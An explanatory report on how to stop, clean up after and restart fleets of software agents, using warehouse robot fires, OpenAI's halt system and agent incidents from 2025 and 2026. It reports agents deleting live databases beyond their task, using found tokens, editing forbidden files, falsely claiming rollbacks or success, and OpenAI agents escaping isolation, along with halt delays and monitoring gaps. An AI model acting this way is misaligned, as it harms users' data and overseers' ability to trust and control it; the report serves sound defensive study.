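At 01:41 on 5 February 2019, an electrical fault during charging set a robot on fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) gives the timeline. The air-sampling detection system didn't detect the fire. An engineer saw it at 02:15, and staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. They turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service, about an hour after the fire had started. Seven fire services fought the fire for four days, deep inside a grid that nobody could get into, and the building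 was a total loss. The fire cost £110 million by Ocado's figures, according to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021).

The fire service says that shutting off the sprinklers contributed significantly to their failure. Leaving them on might still not have saved the building, because the fire had been burning for 45 minutes when the sprinklers started. According to The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters*, some firefighters said that robots kept moving around the grid while crews fought the fire. If so, either nobody had ordered the fleet to stop or the order hadn't worked.

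The second fire, at Erith in London on 16 July 2021, ended much better. About 800 staff left the building before the fire brigade arrived. London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021) records that the brigade was called at 12:42 and had the fire under control by 02:17 the next morning. Logistics Matters reported that the brigade at first called the cause unclear. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision of three robots and put the damage at less than 1% of the grid. The site was working again on 18 July, whereas the Andover warehouse was still unfinished more than two years after its fire, according to The Grocer.

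Ocado credits fire measures it added after a 2019 safety review. After the Andover fire, it removed the robots' plastic lids and fitted heat sensors and extra smoke detectors, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. Ocado is the only source for the cause of the Erith fire and the extent of the damage, and it sells this technology to other grocers, though its quick return to work supports the damage figure. The new measures may not deserve all the credit, because the Erith fire happened at midday with hundreds of people in the building, which made it easier to notice than the Andover fire at 01:41.

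The engineers in the example fleet could easily make a mistake like the one with the sprinklers. An engineer repairing a database in a hurry might switch off the program that blocks large deletions because it keeps rejecting the repair. Both engineers should have to agree before it is switched off, and the program should switch itself back on after a few minutes unless they both extend the time.

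### Choosing how much to stop

The engineers can halt one agent, close one resource or stop the whole fleet.

| What they halt | How | When it is enough | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | Withdraw its login and end its programs and helper agents | The fault is confined to one task | Other agents with the same faulty instructions |
| One resource | Refuse all access to it | The damage is in one place | Agents that have already read bad data |
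| The whole fleet | Block every agent's access to its AI model | The fault is in something all the agents share, or nobody knows the cause | Scripts and scheduled jobs that agents started earlier |

Stopping the whole fleet briefly reduces output only slightly. A fleet that makes eighty changes in an eight-hour day loses fewer than two during a ten-minute halt.

Interrupted work is a bigger problem. Suppose each agent spends a tenth of its time in the middle of something that it shouldn't leave half done. Halting one agent at a random moment then has a 10% chance of leaving a mess. If the agents work independently, the chance that a halt of all twenty catches at least one of them at a bad moment is

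1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

and on average it catches two. The engineers should therefore be ready to clean up after almost every full halt.

### From alarm to standstill

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job in the company's AI research and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops an agent by blocking the model call it must make before each new action. Monitoring software sends Control Room the suspect job's number. When the job next calls the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the call. The refusal can be delayed because earlier permission checks are stored temporarily and can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to reduce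 this delay to zero.

The check runs where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the model rejects all calls until the system is working again. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

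If each agent in the example fleet takes one action every two seconds, the fleet could do a lot in that time:

20 agents × 35 seconds / 2 seconds per action = 350 actions

OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞. At the same pace, those agents would take 175,000 actions before the halt took full effect.

Blocking the model also doesn't stop anything the agents have already started. If agent 12 has launched a script that converts ten records a second, the script will keep running after the agent stops. The database should therefore reject a halted agent's writes too, including those from its scripts. If it rejects them immediately, none of the fleet's 350 actions can change the database, though some may still send an email or call an outside service.

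People can take far longer to act than the halt system does. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got past its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped after two and a half hours. The table shows how many actions one agent would take in each of these periods at the example fleet's pace, with Control Room's delay for comparison.

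| Period | Time | Actions by one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until software detected the behaviour | Up to 15 minutes | 450 |
| Until a person began checking | 3 minutes | 90 |
| Until the job stopped | 2.5 hours | 4,500 |
| Control Room's longest delay | 35 seconds | 17 or 18 |

Stopping the job after 30 minutes of checking would have prevented 3,600 actions, whereas reducing the 35 seconds to zero would have prevented at most 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, said that for the most serious alerts, teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If the September alert was in that class, the team took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

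The rule is a good one, because a team that can't decide has to stop the job. But twenty agents could take 18,000 actions in 30 minutes, so in the example fleet, the monitoring program could halt the suspect agent immediately while the engineers take up to half an hour to decide about the other nineteen.

### When a sudden halt does harm

Stopping every robot at once can cause crashes. Ogorelysheva and colleagues cite earlier work that found secondary collisions after system-wide emergency stops. Differences in braking distance are one possible reason. With the brakes described earlier, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres a second needs 2.6 metres to stop, and one travelling at 1 metre a second needs 0.8. If the slower vehicle is 1.5 metres ahead when both begin to stop, the faster one has only 2.3 metres in which to stop, so it hits the slower one.

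The danger in stopping a software agent is often that it has done something but not yet recorded it. For example, an engineer might halt an agent after it tells a payment provider to refund a customer $40 but before it marks the refund as paid. When the agent restarts, its records show an unpaid refund, so it pays again. To prevent this, each refund can have its own number, which the agent saves before contacting the provider and sends with the request. If the provider receives the same number twice, it pays only once.

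In other cases the harm begins while the agents are stopped. If agent 12 changes the password for the customer database and stops before giving the new one to the program that uses it, customers can't log in until somebody notices.

The engineers therefore need one command for agents to finish what they can't safely leave and then stop, and another to halt them immediately. Machine builders have a similar choice between braking under power and cutting the power. The first command is better for planned maintenance or an overloaded merge queue. It needs a time limit, perhaps one minute, because an agent could otherwise keep finding reasons to continue. The fleet could take up to 600 more actions in that minute.

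The immediate halt is for cases where the agent's next actions could do more harm than an unfinished job. For example, an agent that is deleting customer records by mistake should be stopped at once. If its work can't be left half finished, another program can take over, as when a conversion loses its lease.

The same reasoning applies if the halt system fails. At OpenAI, the model then rejects all calls, which seems right for research on models that might escape their isolation. In the example fleet, an immediate halt would leave an average of two jobs unfinished. If the halt system fails without any sign of misbehaviour or tampering, the engineers might prefer to give agents a minute to finish.

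### Cleaning up half-finished changes

After a halt, the engineers have to find out what each agent was doing. Edits in private copies can wait, but changes to shared systems need a log. The agent's software should write each log entry before it acts, because a halt between an action and a later entry would leave an action that nobody knows about. The worst result of writing the entry first is a record of an action that never happened, which the engineers can check.

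Each entry should also include instructions for undoing the action. The engineers then undo the actions in reverse order, starting with the last. Suppose agent 12 added a column to the customer table, changed the program to use it and released the new version. The released program would fail if the engineers removed the column first, so they have to restore the old version of the program before removing the column.

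Sometimes it's better to finish the job than to undo it. If agent 7 has since merged code that uses the new column, removing the column would break that code as well. The log should mark actions that nobody can undo, such as emails to customers, so the engineers can decide whether to send a correction.

### Deciding who may restart

Anyone who works with the fleet should be able to stop it, but restarting it needs more care. If a ten-minute halt turns out to be needless, the example fleet completes one or two fewer changes. A premature restart could let the original fault keep doing damage, perhaps while an engineer is still repairing it.

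No agent should be able to lift a halt on itself or on another agent. One engineer could confirm that the cause is known and the half-finished changes are dealt with, and a second could then order the restart. If only one engineer is on duty at night, that engineer could restart agents in disposable copies of the shared systems and leave the originals closed until morning.

OpenAI restarted paused research in stages in the summer of 2026. After models broke out of a test and into systems at another company, Hugging Face, it had paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI said in August that it soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Some workloads needed further changes first, and a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its next model, were still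 paused in August.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI brought back the internal model that kept probing its surroundings, with restricted access, after turning the incidents into new tests and rebuilding parts of its monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presents a full safety case, meaning a complete argument from evidence that the run is safe, as a goal.

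These steps are sensible, but they didn't prevent another escape. The agent that reached an outside chatbot did so about a month after OpenAI described its tighter controls. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers, 日本時事新聞 reports. A restart should therefore start small, with close monitoring, even when the engineers think they have fixed the cause.

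The engineers could restart the example fleet with two agents in the shared repository, watch them for an hour and then add a few more at a time. A two-hour halt leaves a backlog of about twenty changes, so they will be tempted to restart all the agents at once. Each agent should get a new lease, so that the database rejects delayed writes from before the halt, and should reread its files before doing anything else.

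The engineers don't have to restart the agents involved in the fault. The dead-zone method still lacks a way to return a trapped robot to service, but engineers can delete a suspect agent and give its original request to a new one. They should keep the old agent's log for the investigation. If the fault was in the request or in instructions that all the agents share, the engineers have to correct it first, or the new agent is likely to fail in the same way.

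## Checking software agent incidents against fleet practice

Most of the evidence for fleet practices comes from warehouses, simulations and small trials. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of those practices, because software agents damaged systems that people were using. In most of the well-documented incidents, a single agent deleted live data. Agents have also left test environments at AI companies, but those cases mainly concern containment rather than how agents share a system.

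### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent, which writes programs from plain-language requests. He declared a code freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and by SaaStr's count warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent then ran a database command that deleted 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles.

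heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that previews, tests and live use all relied on one database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wrongly told Lemkin a rollback was impossible, and that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The app was only a demonstration, but it used real records.

Replit accepted the blame, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. SaaStr admits it never suspected that the two shared a database, and doubts that Replit's new planning-only mode can enforce a freeze. The freeze was like a keep-out sign in a warehouse aisle while fleet control kept routing robots through it.

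### A patch to a live service, September 2025

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) lists 547 confirmed safety failures from 16,586 user reports about coding models. In one, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service on Cloudflare, a hosting network, without changing any existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the service failed to start. The agent then said it had reversed the change, but the change was still there.

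The agent also added a code library without checking that it worked on Cloudflare's servers. The library didn't work there, and the live service crashed. The developer had to restore an earlier version in a hurry and lost several hours. This account comes from the developer's bug report.

### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what caused an interruption at AWS in mid-December. GeekWire reports that the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour outage. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

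Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro, by default, asks for authorization before taking any action.

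The two accounts are largely compatible. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro made the changes, and to delete an environment, an agent needs both a bad plan and enough permission to carry it out. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which makes sense whichever account is right. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools, which Amazon says happened in a part of the company outside AWS.

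### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a login failed. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

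The next morning, rental firms had no booking records for the customers at their counters. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Crane blamed Cursor because the agent ignored a safety rule, and blamed Railway, saying that all its tokens had full permissions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment. The token in this incident covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

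Each has a point. A token limited to the test environment couldn't have touched the live database. But Crane had created the token in this incident to manage web addresses, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any project token that allows that but forbids deletion. If PocketOS had needed the token for its live service, limiting it to the live environment might not have helped.

Crane also published the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. Replit's agent was just as definite in its false claim that a rollback was impossible.

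### A test copy with links to live files, September 2026

A developer working on software for stock-option data asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were actually links to folders of live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 it was supposed to delete, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article. It also deleted the stored versions that Git needed to restore the live files.

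The agent reported the mistake itself, telling the developer to stop and read its message. The story is based on the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and TechRadar's headline includes the word "allegedly".

### Incidents with several agents

Few incidents involving several agents are documented, and most of the accounts come from the people who ran the agents. *Fleet Interference* (kody-w, 2026) describes one in which a person set off the damage. While a fleet was saving changes to a shared repository, the developer kody-w downloaded its latest work. Git set kody-w's unsaved edits aside, brought in the fleet's changes and tried to reapply the edits. The edits conflicted with the fleet's changes, which corrupted six files. kody-w then resolved the conflicts by hand but chose an out-of-date version, and saving it overwrote the fleet's work. One file lost its records of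 all 136 agents.

Every step was an ordinary use of Git. Under the new rule, anyone doing more than a trivial job while the fleet is running must work in a separate copy, which is also how Carlini and Cursor each kept their agents from interfering with one another.

Steepworks reports that on 20 March 2026, one of five agents in a shared working copy switched to an earlier version of the code, and hours of the others' unsaved work vanished without an error message. Git normally refuses a switch that would overwrite unsaved edits, so the account probably leaves out a step, such as a forced switch. 孫昊 describes a smaller loss in *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*. One agent's forced upload erased 30 minutes of another's work, and the developer recovered it in under five minutes.

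Recovering from a collision between agents can do more damage than the collision itself. In a bug report to Cursor, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a user says that agents overwrote one another's edits and that the clean-up then wiped earlier unsaved work.

A fleet can also block itself without losing any data. agent.ceo describes a coordinating agent that restarted every two seconds because the launch program didn't recognise a setting and paused only that long between sessions. Each incoming message cut the pause shorter. The agent never had time to read its messages, so it assigned no work and all the other agents sat idle. Lengthening the pause after each failed start would probably have ended this livelock, provided new messages couldn't cancel the pause.

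Collisions may be more common than these few reports suggest, because they often leave no trace. *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to the same stored value at once, and in all 20 trials they overwrote each other without triggering an error. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) ran 600 sessions across six kinds of task and found agents acting on out-of-date information in 90 of them. All 90 were among the 100 sessions in which agents shared information they could change. Both are laboratory results, and the second used one older model, GPT-4o, so they show how easily such faults arise, not how often they occur in companies.

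### Six incidents, four questions

The table puts the same questions to the five single-agent incidents and to kody-w's, the best described of those with several agents.

| Incident | Was the resource reserved? | Was permission limited in scope and time? | Could a person have stopped it in time? | Was there a safe state to return to? | Would fleet practice have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
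| Replit | No, the freeze was only an instruction | No | No sign of any warning | Yes, but the agent denied it | Yes, with a separate test database |
| Cloudflare patch | No | No, it could edit forbidden files | Unknown | Yes, the earlier version | **No** for the crash, yes for the settings file |
| AWS and Kiro | Unknown | No, the role was too broad | Perhaps, if Kiro had asked first | Apparently, but recovery reportedly took 13 hours | Probably, with a narrower role |
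| PocketOS | No | No, the token was long-lived and covered the account | No, it took nine seconds | Yes, but it took Railway days to recover the data | Yes, with a token that couldn't delete live data |
| kody-w's fleet | No | Not the issue, since a person made the change | No, Git gave no clear warning | Probably, in Git's history | Yes, with separate copies |
| Linked test copy | No | No, the test copy led to live files | No, it took 103 seconds | Not in Git, whose stored versions were gone too | Yes, with read-only access to live files |

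In all five single-agent incidents, the agent had more permission than its task required. A reservation would have mattered most in kody-w's case, where two parties were changing the same files. Real incidents therefore support practices that limit permission much more strongly than practices that manage traffic. Traffic control could still be useful for a fleet of twenty, since incidents involving a single agent can't include collisions between agents.

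An emergency stop would have come too late in the fastest cases. The agent with the linked test copy deleted about 540 files a second. OpenAI's emergency stop can take 35 seconds to act. With that delay, the agent would have deleted about 19,000 files even if somebody had ordered a halt at the first deletion. A single command deleted PocketOS's database, so stopping the agent afterwards would not have saved it.

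A check before a deletion or a delay before the data is erased helps in such cases. Railway already kept data for 48 hours after a deletion through its website, but the route the agent used erased data at once. Railway has since extended the delay to that route, so a person now has two days to notice and undo a deletion. The delay protects customers only if somebody tells them about the deletion and the agent's token can't cut the delay short.

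Lemkin and Crane both had recoverable data without knowing it. Lemkin at first believed the agent when it said his data couldn't be recovered, and Crane's backups had disappeared from Railway's control panel. The engineers in the example fleet should practise restoring the customer table before they need to, and keep written instructions where no agent can change them.

The Cloudflare crash is the incident that fleet practice would not have prevented. The developer had asked the agent to add code, so it had a proper reason to do so, and no other agent was involved. A test on a copy of Cloudflare's environment would probably have revealed the fault, but that is ordinary software testing rather than a lesson from warehouse fleets.

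Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up a database at $375 a month for a small set of test data. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when about $30 would have been enough. The agent was allowed to create databases, so a yes-or-no permission would not have helped, but a spending limit would have. Agents also misjudge what people want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, attributes about 10% of the problems it found to agents that did more than the developer had asked, for example by treating a question as permission to change code. Permissions can limit the damage from such an agent but won't correct its misunderstanding of the request.

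Six incidents can't show how often any of this happens. Each became public because a customer complained, employees talked to a newspaper, or a developer wrote about it, and a dramatic deletion is more likely to become public in these ways than gradual confusion between two agents. Al Hasan and Biswas's larger collection also depends on what users chose to report. It contains 134 destructive operations and 100 cases in which an agent got around an access limit, so a team shouldn't assume that every limit holds.

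### Who has to report an incident

US employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. Sanders and colleagues searched the resulting severe injury reports for robot accidents, which have no standard code. The reporting rule doesn't cover near misses, so Nissan's double dispatch would not have had to be reported unless somebody had been badly hurt.

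Reporting on AI agents has different gaps.

| System | Who reports | What it covers | Main gap for agent fleets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA's severe injury rule | Employers, by law | Deaths and certain severe injuries | Ignores damage to data |
| Voluntary incident databases | Volunteers, researchers or news-gathering software | Events that somebody has made public | Miss whatever companies keep private |
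| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable general-purpose models, by law | Serious incidents | Most lost company data falls below the threshold |
| Paris Call | Countries and companies that signed it | Alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary, with no deadlines |

The voluntary databases repeat errors from the news they collect. A report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is partly AI-generated and refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. A researcher who counted permanent losses from such entries would overcount them.

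Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) took more care in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They required a source and a supporting quotation for each of their 487 records, and separated real harm from demonstrations by researchers. Of the 92 records with no attacker, 87 involved real harm. But the public sources lacked most of what a fleet manager needs to know. For 390 records, there was no information on whether any safeguard had worked, and the registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown for all 487. Kumar and colleagues couldn't analyse the agent's authority or whether anyone could reverse the action, because too few records included those details. Most answers to this section's four questions would therefore be missing across the 487 records. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

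The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents. The definition covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. None of the six incidents clearly qualifies. PocketOS comes closest, because its customers lost records they needed, but Railway recovered them. The duty falls on providers, so a company that only runs twenty coding agents would usually not have to report an incident.

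Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Such alerts could spread warnings quickly among the signatories, but they are unlikely to cover near misses such as two agents almost erasing each other's work.

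There is no good public record of near misses for either robots or agents. Aviation has a better one, built from reports that pilots and others send to a voluntary system run by NASA. NASA merges several accounts of one event into a single record and warns that the reports can't be used to work out how often something happens. After the forklift death in Washington State, investigators published what other sites should change, but they were able to do so only because somebody had died. Amazon says it reviews its own incidents whether or not they affect customers, but other companies can't learn from those reviews unless Amazon publishes them.

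### What a near-miss log would record

A near miss between robots is easy to define because fleet control can measure how close they came to each other. A near miss between agents could be any case where one agent's action would have damaged another's work if the timing had been slightly different or a check had failed.

Rajiv (2026), in *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't*, describes the kind of event that rarely gets logged. One agent was told to check what was staged in the repository before committing, because other agents might be working there. Minutes later, the writer of that warning committed two files to the same repository without checking, while two other agents were deleting files. A Git commit includes every staged change, no matter who staged it, so the other agents' deletions could have gone in too.

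Suppose something similar happens in the example fleet, with agents 7 and 12 sharing one working copy. A useful entry might look like this.

| What to record | Example | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The resource and its version | Shared working copy, version 4,812 | Finding other work based on the same version |
| The agents, their logins and their instructions | Agents 7 and 12, instruction set 31 | Finding other agents likely to make the same mistake |
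| What each was allowed to do | Both could edit, delete and commit | Deciding which permission to remove |
| What each had last read | Agent 7 had not checked for waiting changes | Detecting decisions based on old information |
| The actions in order, by one clock | 14:02:10, agent 7 commits. 14:02:30, agent 12 marks 30 files for deletion | Reconstructing the event |
| The margin | 20 seconds | Ranking near misses by how close they came |
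| What prevented the damage | Luck, since no check ran | Separating safeguards that worked from good fortune |
| Whether anyone could have undone it | Yes, until the next release | Estimating how bad it could have been |

The entry for what prevented the damage matters most. If the repository rejects agent 7's commit because agent 12 has changes waiting, a safeguard has worked, and the engineers may only need to find out why it was needed. If the two agents avoided a conflict only because they acted 20 seconds apart, the engineers need to add a safeguard.

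The times and actions have to come from the repository, the database and the lease service, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an incident in which Google's Gemini coding agent checked the folder it was moving files out of, found it empty and declared that stage complete. The user then found that the files were gone, but a log built from the agent's messages would have recorded a success.

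Engineers need to be able to sort log entries by resource as well as by agent. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three agents respond to a slow database. One doubles its capacity, another sees spare capacity and starts to merge databases, and a third sends more traffic through them. Two minutes later the database is down, and no agent's log shows an error. Sorting the entries by resource would put the three actions side by side.

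Near misses are worth recording because there are so many more of them than accidents. Suppose agent 12's deletions are waiting in the shared copy for 3 minutes of every hour, and agent 7 makes four unchecked commits a day at random moments. Each commit has a 3/60, or 5%, chance of including the deletions. Over a five-day week, the chance of no accident is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A log of accidents alone would gain about one entry a week, while a log of unchecked commits would gain twenty. By the end of the first day, the engineers would have four examples of an agent committing without checking. They could then have the repository reject any commit that includes files the committing agent hasn't edited, which would protect agent 12's work whether or not agent 7 checks.
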